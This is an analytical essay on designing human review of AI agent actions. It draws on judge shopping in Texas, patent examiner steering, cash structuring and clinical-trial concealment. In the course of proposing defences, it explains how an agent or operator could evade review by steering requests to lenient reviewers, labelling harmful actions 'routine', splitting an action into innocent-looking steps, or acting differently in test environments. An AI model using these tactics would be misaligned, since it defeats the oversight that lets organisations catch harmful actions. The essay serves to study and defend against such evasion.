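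The policy is not binding, because the statute lets district courts decide how to divide their own work. Van Tatenhove told judges that the policy should not be read as limiting their discretion. Within the month, the Northern District of Texas declined to adopt it, Law Dork reported, so it had no effect in one of the districts where people were choosing judges most openly.

The federal government has since begun filing there too. In 2025 the Justice Department sued Texas in O'Connor's division to stop the state from offering in-state tuition to undocumented students. Paxton declined to defend the state's policy, and O'Connor ended it that afternoon. In June 2026 Texas sued the Justice Department over a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases indefinitely. Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours to Box in Future Presidents*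 is openly hostile to both parties, but its timeline comes from the court's timestamps. Texas filed at 1:51 p.m., the two sides jointly asked for a ruling at 2:59, and O'Connor granted much of what they wanted at 6:29.

In an ordinary lawsuit, an opponent can object to the choice of court or appeal the ruling. Monica Haymond, a law professor, told Talking Points Memo that a ruling like this one can stand because no opposing party is left to appeal. AI review is more like these two suits, because the AI system and its operator both seek approval for the action and there is usually nobody else to object to the choice of reviewer.

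The Northern District was still assigning cases to judges by division in September 2026, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy decisions* (2026). O'Connor is now the district's chief judge, so federal law makes him responsible for ensuring that the court follows its assignment rules.

### The case for local divisions

The ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* notes that single-judge divisions exist in rural areas where courthouses are very far apart. Someone in Amarillo with a claim against a local employer benefits from a nearby court and a judge who knows the area. The Judicial Conference accepts this and, in its guidance, tells courts to weigh the convenience of local judges.

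That argument is weak for a suit over national policy. Mead observes in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* that nobody has suggested Texas files in small divisions because they are convenient. The committee behind the 2024 policy likewise thought that a local court matters less when a ruling may affect the whole state or country. A case that ends in under five hours with no opponent also has little need for a courthouse near the witnesses.

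Defenders also say that plaintiffs have always chosen among courts, and that choosing a division is no different. Mead replies that picking a group of judges is categorically different from picking one judge. The shares in the Northern District suggest that the difference is one of degree. A plaintiff who files in Lubbock picks a group of two judges and has a two-in-three chance of getting Hendrix, which is much closer to choosing him than to drawing a judge in Dallas.

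Law Dork contrasts the freedom of plaintiffs in Texas with the long investigation of the lawyers in Alabama. The difference in treatment is unfair, but the two groups also did different things. The Alabama lawyers abandoned a judge whom a court had already assigned, which a court can treat as misconduct. A plaintiff in Amarillo has no assignment to evade and would be punished only for filing at the nearest courthouse, so the court has to change the pool of judges instead.

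### Related cases: a pool of one

A plaintiff can also reach a known judge by claiming that a new case is related to one the judge already has. Under a 2003 plan in the Western District of Texas, if the plaintiff lists a related pending case on the new suit's cover sheet, the clerk must send the suit to that case's judge.

Macfarlane describes the best-known example. For fourteen years, Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in Manhattan, received a series of lawsuits over stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people in the street. Each counted as related to an earlier one, and she had encouraged the plaintiffs to mark them that way. In 2013 she ruled that New York City's use of the practice was unconstitutional. That autumn the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, took the litigation away from her because she had compromised the appearance of impartiality,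 partly through her use of the related-case rule. It later clarified that it had not found misconduct.

The trial court also amended its rule so that no judge could decide alone whether a case was related. In the Western District of Texas, the *Order Assigning the Business of the Court as It Relates to Patent Cases* (2024) requires a party who wants to join a case to a related one to justify the move to the judge who would lose the case, rather than to the judge who would gain it.

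A related-action rule for AI systems can be abused in the same way if it relies on the operator's word that actions are related. Suppose an operator knows which reviewer is lenient and can see who handled each past request. The operator submits harmless actions until one is assigned to that reviewer, which has a 90% chance of happening within 22 requests. The operator then labels a harmful action as a follow-up, which sends it to the lenient reviewer and raises its chance of approval from 0.105 to 0.6.

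The software itself should therefore determine whether two actions are related, by comparing their effects as it would to catch a resubmission. A reviewer should not be able to claim an action by calling it related either. Related actions should still go to the same reviewer, because otherwise an operator could split one harmful action among reviewers who each see only a piece.

### Small pools in AI review

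An organisation can end up with small pools for reasons as innocent as the distance between Texas courthouses. Perhaps only two people understand the payment system, or a product has its own approvers, or one engineer is awake at 3 a.m. in the office that covers the night. If a pool of *n* people includes the lenient reviewer from the ten-reviewer example and the rest are strict, a harmful action's chance of approval is

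(0.6 + 0.05(*n* − 1)) / *n* = 0.05 + 0.55/*n*.

| People in the pool | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 32.5% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 20 | 8% |

Small pools raise the risk only when somebody can choose the pool. If the organisation splits the ten reviewers into five teams of two and harmful actions reach each team equally often, one team approves 32.5% of those it receives and the other four approve 5%, so the average is still 10.5%.

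An AI agent could refund a customer by sending a payment, which the finance team reviews, or by editing the balance in a billing database, which the database team reviews. Careful wording may also change how the software classifies a request, a problem familiar to patent offices. In the refund example, though, the agent could describe either action honestly, just as a state may have a legitimate right to sue in several divisions. One remedy is to draw reviewers from all the teams that could properly review the action. With two people on each team, this creates a pool of four and cuts the harmful action's chance of approval from 32.5% to about 19%.

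The Judicial Conference's policy suggests a broader version of this rule. Actions that affect only one team's systems could stay with that team, while those that affect several departments or every customer would go to a reviewer drawn at random from the whole organisation. If an agent widens an action after the draw, say from one test account to all accounts, the software should send it to the larger pool. The Northern District of Texas opted out of the policy, and teams should not be free to do the same.

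### How large a pool should be

Most of the benefit comes from the first few reviewers. Going from one reviewer to five cuts the chance of approval by 44 percentage points, and going from five to ten cuts it by another 5.5. A minimum of about five would be a reasonable starting point for actions that could do serious harm, though the right number depends on how many reviewers are lenient and how lenient the worst one is.

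The number of reviewers in a pool can be misleading, however, if one of them gets most of the requests. Before September 2022, Kacsmaryk received 95% of Amarillo's civil cases. If a lenient reviewer received 95% of a pool's requests and a strict colleague took the rest, a harmful action would pass about 57% of the time, compared with 32.5% if each were equally likely to be selected. Limiting the share that any one person can receive is safer. A cap of 20% requires at least five reviewers, and the organisation cannot reach that number by adding names that the software hardly ever selects.

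The cap should apply to the people available when the request arrives. Macfarlane gives an example from the Southern District of Florida, where the clerk said that Judge Aileen Cannon had been more likely than usual to draw the criminal case against Donald Trump in June 2023. Some senior judges had probably reached their yearly quota by then and dropped out of the draw. An agent that submits requests at all hours will sometimes submit one when most of the pool is asleep. If too few people are available, the software can hold the request until morning or add reviewers from another team. For urgent actions, waiting may do more harm than using a small pool, so the organisation needs a large enough on-call list.

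A larger pool also sends some cases to people with less relevant expertise. Albright had practised patent law before he became a judge. *The Future Of WDTX Patent Litigation After Judge Albright* (Lantier, Cohen and Herriot, 2026) reports that his successor in Waco, Christopher Wolfe, came from a state court. *What To Know About Litigating IP Before Judges Davis, Wolfe* (Kass, 2026) reports that Wolfe was new to patent law. Similarly, a finance specialist asked to approve a database change may miss a danger that a database engineer would spot.

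Suppose there are still five teams of two, and that strict reviewers wrongly approve 5% of harmful actions in their own field and 15% in other fields. The lenient reviewer still approves 60% in every field.

| How harmful actions reach a team | Draw within the team | Draw from all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly among the teams | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| Always sent to the lenient reviewer's team | 32.5% | 18.5% |

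Specialists are the better choice if nobody can steer actions to a team, but drawing reviewers from the whole organisation becomes safer once operators steer more than about a third of the harmful actions. So an organisation that can reliably stop operators from choosing the team should do that first and keep its specialists.

For the most dangerous actions it could require two approvals, one from the specialist team and one from a reviewer drawn from everyone else. Even when an operator has picked the lenient reviewer's team, a harmful action then passes only about 5% of the time (0.325 × 0.15). Requiring two approvals doubles the number of reviews and rejects more harmless actions. The 5% figure also assumes that the two reviewers judge independently, so the second should decide before learning that a specialist has approved.

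## Describing an application to reach an easier examiner: US patents

A Texas plaintiff can choose a judge by choosing a courthouse. Every US patent application goes to the same office, but its wording helps determine which team examines it, so an applicant can influence which examiners might be assigned to it.

### From the text to the examiner

A patent application describes an invention and makes *claims*, which define what the patent's owner could stop others from doing. Righi and Simcoe (2018) explain in *Patent Examiner Specialization* how the US Patent and Trademark Office matched applications to examiners from late 2000 to 2012. A contractor took keywords from the application's text and compared them with the keywords for about 450 technical classes and more than 150,000 subclasses. The class determined the *art unit*, a team of examiners who work on one kind of technology. The unit's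 supervisor could correct the class or ask to transfer the application to another unit before choosing an examiner.

The Office has since changed its classification system and begun to automate the matching of applications to examiners. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s Increased Automation of Patent Assignments is Good for the Patent System* (2022) predicts that machine learning will make the matching cheaper, faster and more consistent. The software still has to work from a description the applicant wrote.

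### How much the examiner and the unit matter

Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,846 applications from January 2001 until the Office granted them or the applicants gave up. Examiners with at least eight years' experience granted patents 11 percentage points more often than colleagues in the same art unit with less than two years. The experienced examiners also searched less thoroughly for *prior art*, the earlier patents and publications that can show an invention is not new.

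About 2,700 of the inventions had also gone to the European Patent Office. When that office had granted a patent, experienced and new American examiners were about equally likely to grant one too. When it had rejected the application, the experienced examiners were more likely than the new ones to grant a patent. Lemley and Sampat don't treat the European decisions as correct, but a lenient reviewer would produce the same pattern by agreeing with strict colleagues about good applications and approving more of the bad ones.

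Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, traced much of the leniency to a lack of time. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by 10% to 15%. Using 1.4 million applications, they compared the same examiners before and after promotion, which rules out strict examiners quitting as the explanation. As examiners moved up the grades, their time per application roughly halved and their grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. The highest promotions also free examiners from having a colleague check their work, but the lower ones change little besides the time allowed.

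American law worsens the effect of the time shortage, because an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejection must grant the patent. Software for approving AI actions can reverse that default by refusing any action the reviewer has not approved, although a hurried reviewer can still click "approve".

An application's class affects both who examines it and how much time the examiner has. At one junior grade, the Office allowed 45.1 hours for an application about artificial intelligence and 19.7 hours for one about compound tools.

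Differences between art units grew sharply after *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), a Supreme Court decision about a method for reducing financial risk. *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office* (Kesan and Wang, 2020) describes the test the Court applied. An examiner first asks whether a claim involves an abstract idea. If it does, the claim must add something inventive to qualify for a patent.

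The *Alice* patents had gone through art units that handle business methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Post-Alice, Allowances are a Rare Sighting in Business-Method Art Units* (2014). Many of these units belong to Technology Center 3600, one of the Office's eight large divisions. IPWatchdog's *The Most Likely Art Units for Alice Rejections* (2015) reports that the average share of applications allowed in that center fell from 79.8% before the decision to 44.7% after it. Patent Progress (2018), a policy blog, attributes nearly all the increase in eligibility rejections to the center's business-method units. JD Supra's *Years After Alice* reports that the rejection rate in Technology Center 2100, which handles computing, barely changed at first but rose later.

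These figures give a company with software for, say, pricing insurance a reason to prefer that the Office treat the software as computing. They do not show how the same application would fare in two different units, because business methods are more exposed to the *Alice* test whichever unit examines them.

### Whether units assign examiners at random

Lemley and Sampat questioned about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors. Most supervisors assigned applications within a subclass by the last digit of the serial number, which the Office issues in sequence. A minority gave the oldest waiting application to whoever was free, so faster examiners got more applications. Nobody described sorting applications by how likely they were to succeed.

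Righi and Simcoe used data on 2.7 million applications and 12,338 examiners to test whether applications were assigned randomly. If supervisors had ignored technology within each unit, about 1% of the tests would have rejected random assignment at the 1% level, but about 25% did. Examiners in every technology center specialised, though less in computing than in chemistry or biotechnology. However, they found no evidence that supervisors sent the broadest or most important applications to particular examiners.

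Supervisors may give each examiner certain subclasses and use serial numbers only to assign applications within them, which would explain some of the conflict. It would not explain all of it, because even within one subclass, applications with similar titles and abstracts were more likely to reach the same examiner. Economists who use examiner differences in their own research accept this finding. Written Description (2017), a blog about patent scholarship, quotes two of them, Sampat and Williams, as saying that formal tests of random assignment usually fail.

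After determining the art unit, an applicant's wording may therefore also affect which examiner in that unit gets the application. Specialisation also has a benefit. Righi and Simcoe found that more specialised examiners granted slightly fewer patents, perhaps because they know the prior art better.

### Evidence that applicants steer

Applicants must disclose any relevant prior art they know about. In *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?*, Barber and Diestre (2022) argue that these citations influence who examines an application, and that some firms time them accordingly. In a sample of 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006, they found evidence that firms' first disclosures tended to cite patents that lenient examiners had handled, and that firms tended to wait until the Office had chosen an examiner before citing patents that tough examiners had handled.

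A late citation can be innocent, since a firm may learn of an earlier patent after filing. But that doesn't readily explain why the late citations tended to involve tough examiners, or why the pattern appeared mainly among firms with the most to gain, in fields where competitors seldom sue. Lawsuits matter because patents from lenient examiners are more likely to fail in court. Still, Barber and Diestre inferred the firms' motives from the timing, whereas the Alabama panel could question the lawyers under oath.

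Withholding a citation probably does the firm little harm. *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2010) found that examiners rely mostly on prior art they find themselves. A citation may therefore influence which examiner gets the application more than it informs that examiner's decision. An approval form for AI actions could have the same weakness if the software uses a field such as "purpose" to choose the pool of reviewers, but the reviewers hardly read that field.

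The evidence on avoiding the business-method units comes mostly from people who give or sell advice. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* (2017) describes a strategy of stressing technical features in the title, abstract and first claim, and warns that this could hide an invention's real purpose. It found more patents using the term "artificial intelligence" in those places, but calls the data preliminary and the sample small. LexisNexis' *Strategic Drafting with Patent Analytics Tools* promotes software for drafting applications to reach favourable units.

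Commenters on the article were blunter. One said his group did everything it could to stay out of Technology Center 3600, and that the Office now sent the group's applications there less often. Another advised lawyers to check the art unit on the filing receipt and, if it was a business-method unit, to consider redrafting and refiling. He also described a credit card company whose chief patent counsel believed its lawyers knew how to avoid those units, even though the Office kept assigning its applications to them.

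These accounts show that some lawyers try to steer applications, but not how often they succeed. The drop reported in Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice* doesn't show this either, because companies may have either relabelled their inventions or stopped filing applications for them.

Some of the new wording changed what the patents covered. The average length of the first claim in issued patents grew by about 8.5% between 2015 and 2016 and by another 16% the next year. A longer claim usually covers less, because a competitor has to match every element to infringe. Unlike narrowing a claim, adding "data structures" to the title may not reduce the applicant's protection.

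### When an AI system labels its own action

Suppose an organisation has two reviewer pools. High-risk actions go to specialists, each of whom would approve a particular harmful action with probability 0.05. Routine actions go to generalists with a minute to spare for each, who would approve the same action with probability 0.4. (The numbers are invented.) If a share *m* of such actions arrives with the label "routine", the overall chance of approval is

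0.05(1 − *m*) + 0.4*m* = 0.05 + 0.35*m*.

An AI system that always chooses the "routine" label gets a 40% chance of approval, even if the software draws the reviewer fairly. Unlike in the Texas examples, adding reviewers to the pool doesn't help if they work under the same conditions.

The AI system may not be trying to deceive anyone. An agent told to free up disk space might sincerely call deleting old backups "routine clean-up", because that is the purpose of the deletion. Operators can produce the same result through the way they write the agent's instructions, or by defining "routine" too broadly.

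Patent lawyers can learn which wording works because the filing receipt names the art unit. Approval software can make that harder by not telling the agent or the operator which pool received a request. But an honest operator will then take longer to notice a classification mistake.

### Who should classify an action

The patent office already has someone other than the applicant classify each application, yet applicants still try to steer theirs to easier examiners. The office's contractor chose the class using keywords from the applicant's text. An independent classifier for AI actions therefore needs information beyond the submitter's description, such as the command itself and the organisation's records of the systems it would touch.

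A separate classifier makes every request slower and more expensive, including the harmless ones. If it is a machine-learning model, its consistency can also help an attacker, because wording that fools it once will probably fool it again. Like the pool and the draw, the classifier should be outside the operator's control.

The best way to classify an action is by what it would do, and the same is true of recognising a resubmission. The software could check whether the organisation can undo the action, how much money it would move, how many customers it would affect and whether it would make anything public. An agent could then reach the easier pool of reviewers only by proposing a less dangerous action, much as a patent applicant gives something up by narrowing a claim.

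Classifying by effect requires engineers to write and maintain rules for every tool the agent can use. Even then, the software can't always predict what a script will do, especially one that downloads further instructions. It also can't always detect harm, because a $500 payment to a supplier may look just like a $500 payment to a fraudster. Broad rules, such as treating every payment to a new account as high-risk, catch more of these cases but also send many harmless actions to the specialists.

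Sending doubtful actions to the stricter pool has a similar drawback. Suppose 50 of an organisation's 1,000 daily actions are high-risk, and the classifier is unsure about a tenth of the other 950. The specialists' workload would rise from 50 actions to 145. Without more staff, they would have about a third as much time for each action, and the patent evidence suggests they would then approve more bad requests. Unless the organisation hires more specialists or reduces the number of doubtful cases, the stricter pool may become less strict.

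A pool can also be too strict. One of the lawyers who commented on avoiding Technology Center 3600 accused its examiners of misrepresenting the law and inventing rejections. The lawyer is an interested party, but people who expect unfair rejections have a reason to mislabel even good requests. Giving both pools the same written standard and enough time would weaken that incentive and reduce the harm from any mislabelled action that gets through, though giving the generalists more time costs money.

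### Checking labels at random

An organisation can also select some actions at random and have a second person classify them without seeing the original label. If the checker always recognises a false label, the chance of catching at least one of *n* false labels is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*, where *a* is the share of actions checked.

| False labels | 1% of actions checked | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
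| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks work well against an agent that habitually mislabels actions, but poorly against a single disastrous action. They can prevent harm only if they happen before the action runs. Checking 5% of 950 routine actions a day would take about four hours (48 checks at five minutes each), and every selected action would have to wait. Concentrating the checks on actions labeled "routine" makes sense because a submitter looking for an easier reviewer would use that label.

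Some disagreement about labels is normal. Righi and Simcoe report that 20% of granted applications changed their main class during examination, and almost 70% changed subclass, because applicants usually amend their claims along the way. The direction of the errors is more informative than their number. In the organisation with 50 high-risk and 950 routine actions a day, a careless but honest submitter who mislabelled 2% of each would send about 19 routine actions to the specialists and one high-risk action to the generalists. If ten high-risk actions went to the generalists and almost no routine ones went to the specialists, the operator would need to explain the pattern.

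### Correcting a label without a new choice of reviewer

If correcting a label triggers a redraw, an operator can use a false label to get a second reviewer. The operator could submit an action under the wrong label, learn who the reviewer was, and report the "mistake" only if that person was strict. A rule against redraws would prevent this, but it would also leave a dangerous database change with a generalist if one was drawn first.

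The software could draw a reviewer from every pool when the request arrives and keep the names secret. If someone later corrects the label, the action would go to the person already drawn from the correct pool, so repeated corrections could not produce a second name from the same pool. Some of the people drawn will be unavailable by then, so the software would also need to draw substitutes in advance. Balancing workloads would also be harder with twenty pools than with two.

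The operator could still try to choose between reviewers by changing the label back and forth. One way to prevent this might be to adapt the Western District of Texas's rule for joining patent cases, under which a party must persuade the judge who would lose the case. A specialist would have to agree before an action moved from the specialists to the generalists, which would take some of the specialist's time even when the correction is plainly right. Moves in the other direction could be automatic, provided that any rejection by the first reviewer still counted.

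## Splitting one action into many: bank deposits and government purchases

Classifying actions by their effects, such as the amount of money they move, makes false labels less useful, but it also gives submitters a reason to split one large action into several small ones. Bank customers and government employees have long done this to stay under fixed dollar limits, and the United States has tried several legal methods to stop them.

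### Cash deposits and the $10,000 report

American banks must generally report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. That threshold still applied in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that his department was considering raising it, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. A customer who deposits $9,500 on Monday and again on Tuesday keeps each deposit below the threshold.

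In 1986 Congress responded to drug-money laundering by making it a crime to *structure* a transaction, which means breaking it up to avoid the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) settled, for a few months, what prosecutors had to prove about a customer's state of mind. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 after an evening of blackjack. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks had the same duty to report, so he bought cashier's checks for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he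 and his wife asked for two checks, then cancelled when staff told them this would require a report.

A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only people who broke the ban "willfully". The majority read this to mean that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he wanted to avoid the report. Justice Ginsburg gave examples of people who split transactions for less sinister reasons. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that the bank's reports would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that a person who knows about the report and splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid it can hardly claim an innocent purpose.

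Investigators had generally not collected evidence about whether defendants knew the law, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Congress removed the willfulness requirement eight months after the decision. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

### Purchases made minutes apart

US government employees can use a payment card for small purchases without seeking competing bids if they consider the price reasonable. The limit for these purchases was originally $2,500 and rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. Most recently, it rose to $15,000 in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies may not divide a larger purchase to stay below the limit.

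Some do so anyway. FEDweek describes an audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs that found one cardholder had bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then another 16 from the same vendor at the same price 22 minutes later. Another cardholder split an order for three copier rentals into three transactions within four minutes. The auditors blamed approving officials for not monitoring cardholders adequately.

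Auditors can easily miss a split if they examine purchases one at a time. The NARA Office of Inspector General (2025), which audits the US National Archives, tested 49 high-risk card transactions out of 11,153 made in a year. If it had chosen the 49 at random, the chance of including both halves of any particular two-part split would have been about 1 in 53,000. To find splits, auditors have to search the full records for suspicious groups and then investigate those.

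Local governments have similar limits on their cards. In Maryland, Prince George's County Council's *Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025) identified 123 possible split transactions in one year and reviewed 13 of them. The Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) found several cases of cardholders splitting transactions to get around their limit. A suspicious group of purchases still needs investigating, because a cardholder might order 16 cables and then find that more are needed.

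### How splitting defeats the review of AI actions

If people review only payments above $10,000, an AI agent can send $36,000 as four payments of $9,000 without anyone reviewing them. Splitting can also work when people review every part, because each reviewer may see too little of the action to recognise it.

Suppose an agent copies customer records into a new folder, gives an outside contractor access, allows connections from outside the company, and switches off the folder's expiry date. Each step has ordinary uses, but together they give an outsider indefinite access to the records.

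The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), which covers cash received by businesses other than banks, gives a similar example. A gambler bets $3,000 at each of five windows at a racetrack. The bets total $15,000, but the racetrack does not have to report them if the staff at each window would not ordinarily know who was betting at the others.

Drawing a reviewer separately for each part scatters an action in the same way. With ten reviewers and four parts, the first part can go to anyone. The second has a 9/10 chance of going to someone new, the third 8/10 and the fourth 7/10. The chance that no reviewer sees two parts is therefore

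(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / 10^4 = 50.4%.

A reviewer who sees two of the four parts may still not recognise the action. The chance that anyone sees at least three is 3.7%.

| Reviewers in the pool | No reviewer sees two parts | One reviewer sees all four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 50.4% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 72.7% | 0.01% |

A larger pool of reviewers makes it harder to steer an action to a lenient one, but it also makes the parts of a split action more likely to go to different reviewers. A fixed rota of ten people would be worse than a random draw in this respect, since four consecutive requests would always go to four different people. Software that balances workloads could have much the same effect.

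Splitting can hurt the attacker, because reviewers must approve every part. In the ten-reviewer example, the whole action has a 10.5% chance of approval. If each of four parts passes independently with probability *p*, all four pass with probability *p*^4, which is higher than 10.5% only if *p* is above about 57%. Splitting therefore helps only when the parts look much safer than the whole. If reviewers would approve each change to the folder 95% of the time, all four would pass about 81% of the time.

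### Adding up the parts

One remedy is a cumulative threshold, which applies to a running total instead of each transaction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* requires a bank to add up the cash deposits it knows about by or for the same person in a day, including those at different branches, and to do the same for withdrawals. Ratzlaf avoided such a total by going to different banks.

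For other businesses, the Code of Federal Regulations uses a twelve-month period. In one example, a customer makes a reportable payment in January and then pays $4,000 in February, $6,000 in March and $12,000 in May. By March, the payments after January total exactly $10,000, so the business does not yet have to report them. The May payment brings the total to $22,000, which the business must report.

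Approval software could keep similar totals of the money sent to each recipient or the files deleted from each system. Like a limit on resubmissions, each total should cover all of the operator's agents and sessions. In the $36,000 example, the second payment would bring the total to $18,000, so the software would hold it for review and the agent would have sent only $9,000.

The length of the counting period matters. With a daily total, an agent could send $9,000 every day, or $270,000 in thirty days, without review. A thirty-day total would prevent this, but it would also send more harmless payments to review. An agent that paid a supplier $500 a day would need approval for the twenty-first payment, which seems tolerable.

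Lowering the threshold is a cruder solution. In September 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, renewed an order that lowers it to $1,000 for businesses such as check cashers in parts of Texas and New Mexico. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), FinCEN also encourages these businesses to report transactions that customers appear to have split to stay below $1,000, so it evidently expects some people to make even smaller transactions. A lower threshold for AI actions would also give reviewers more requests, which tends to make them less strict.

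Cumulative thresholds work only for effects that software can add up. The four changes to the customer folder have no common unit, so no total would reveal the problem.

### Sending connected parts to one reviewer

A related-action rule would send all four changes to the same reviewer, raising the chance of one reviewer seeing them all from 0.1% to 100%. If that reviewer judged the changes together, the chance of approval would fall from 81% back to 10.5%.

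The parts may arrive one at a time, so the person who approves the first cannot yet see the later ones. The software should show the earlier parts alongside each new one. Even then, the reviewer may recognise the danger only after the agent has done something irreversible.

An organisation could decide which actions are connected by adapting the federal test for cash payments. Payments between the same payer and recipient within 24 hours automatically count as related. Payments further apart count only if the recipient knows, or has reason to know, that they belong to a series. For example, a dealer who sells someone $9,000 of gold coins a day for three days in a row must report $27,000 if the dealer has reason to know the sales are connected.

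Approval software could likewise link actions that affect the same files or account within a day. Over longer periods, it could look for evidence of a connection, such as one action using a file that another created. The software should make these links itself rather than rely on what the operator says.

Courts face a related problem when a plaintiff divides one dispute into several lawsuits. Under the rule against *claim splitting*, a plaintiff must generally bring all claims arising from the same events in one suit. After a final judgment, the plaintiff usually cannot sue the same defendant again over a claim left out of the first case. Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court *consolidate* pending cases that share a question of law or fact, even if the parties object.

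Neither rule depends on proof that the plaintiff split the dispute to gain an advantage. Approval software could likewise combine connected requests automatically, without such proof. If a reviewer rejected one part, the software could also hold the others until that reviewer had considered them together. This would delay some harmless work, especially if the software linked actions too broadly.

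Like the same-reviewer rule, a related-action rule makes the first draw matter more. A long task could also take up most of one reviewer's day.

An alternative is to keep drawing a new reviewer for each part but show each reviewer the task's history. Whoever reviewed the fourth change to the folder would see the first three. This spreads the decisions among more people but requires much more reading. For a task with twenty requests, the reviewers would read 210 items in total (1 + 2 + ... + 20), compared with 20 if one person reviewed them all and remembered the earlier ones. For long tasks, assigning one reviewer makes better use of people's time.

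### Reviewing the plan as well as its steps

A reviewer can also examine the whole task before the agent starts. In another example from the federal cash rules, a trustee knows that someone intends to give $45,000 to a trust fund. Five payments of $9,000 then count as one transaction, even if they go into five separate funds under the same trustee. The trustee can tell that the payments belong together before they accumulate.

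An AI agent's plan could give its reviewer the same advance knowledge. The software would compare each later step with the approved plan and send any step that departs from it back to the person who approved it. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people examine plans more closely. But they may reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because they noticed a danger.

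The agent writes the plan, so the plan can be incomplete or vague. "Organise the customer folder" could cover all four changes in the example without revealing that a contractor would get access. Asking for exact files, recipients and permissions would help, but an agent often cannot specify these in advance because its next step depends on the result of the last one. If the plan is too precise, harmless departures from it will keep going back to the reviewer. Reviewing the plan can therefore supplement checks on individual steps but cannot safely replace them.

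### Why intent is difficult to judge

An organisation could also forbid anyone from splitting an action to avoid review, as Congress did for bank deposits. Such a rule makes sense for human operators, because one who told an agent to keep every payment below $10,000 would need a good explanation, and the instruction itself would be evidence.

An AI agent's purpose is harder to judge because the agent does nearly every task as a series of small actions. It typically runs a command, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Four payments of $9,000 might be an attempt to stay below a threshold, or they might pay four invoices. The agent's explanation may not resolve the question, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for either choice.

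Ratzlaf's behaviour made his purpose fairly clear. He learned about the $10,000 limit, began buying checks just below it and cancelled purchases that would have led to a report. An organisation can look for a similar change in an agent's requests after the agent learns of a threshold.

The organisation can also repeat the events under different conditions, which no jury could do with Ratzlaf. It could give the agent the same task many times in a test environment, with a review threshold of $10,000 in half the runs and $20,000 in the other half. If the typical payment rose from $9,000 to $19,000, the threshold would almost certainly be causing the split. If the payments stayed at $9,000, the invoices would be a more likely explanation. The test would be less reliable if the agent recognised the environment as artificial and behaved differently there.

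The organisation can intervene without first establishing the agent's intent. At the time of the Supreme Court's decision in *Ratzlaf*, the government could seize money involved in structuring without proving that the owner had acted willfully. Approval software can similarly combine the parts of an action and hold them for review, regardless of why the action was split. The organisation would need evidence of intent only if it wanted to punish the operator.

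## Predicting the next assignment: clinical trials

A fair draw from a large pool can still be gamed if someone can tell which reviewer comes next. An operator could send harmless actions to the strict reviewers and save a harmful one for a lenient reviewer. The same problem occurs in clinical trials, where staff who enrol patients have often worked out which treatment the next patient would get.

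### Why trials hide the next treatment

A randomised trial assigns each patient at random to the new treatment or a comparison treatment. Patients usually join one at a time, and a doctor decides whether to enrol each one. *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) describes a recruiter who expects the next patient enrolled to get the new treatment and waits for a very sick patient, so as not to "waste" it on a healthier one. The order of treatments is still random, but the two groups of patients differ from the start.

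Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding each assignment until the doctor has irrevocably enrolled the patient. Schulz (1995), in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, complains that researchers carefully produce a random sequence and then neglect to hide it. If the list is pinned to a noticeboard, doctors can see the next assignment even though the sequence is random.

Concealment differs from *blinding*, which hides the treatment after assignment. Blinding is often impossible, since a surgeon knows which operation they performed, but a trial can always hide upcoming assignments. Approval software can likewise hide which reviewer will be assigned next, even if the operator learns the reviewer's name later.

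### How hospital staff learned the assignments

Over eight years, Schulz and a colleague ran more than 20 workshops for junior doctors, with 20 to 25 participants each. After promising anonymity, they asked who had deciphered an assignment sequence or seen someone else do it. More than half the participants at each workshop described at least one instance. Many had worked on several trials, so their answers do not show in what share of trials staff had deciphered the sequence, and Schulz could not estimate it.

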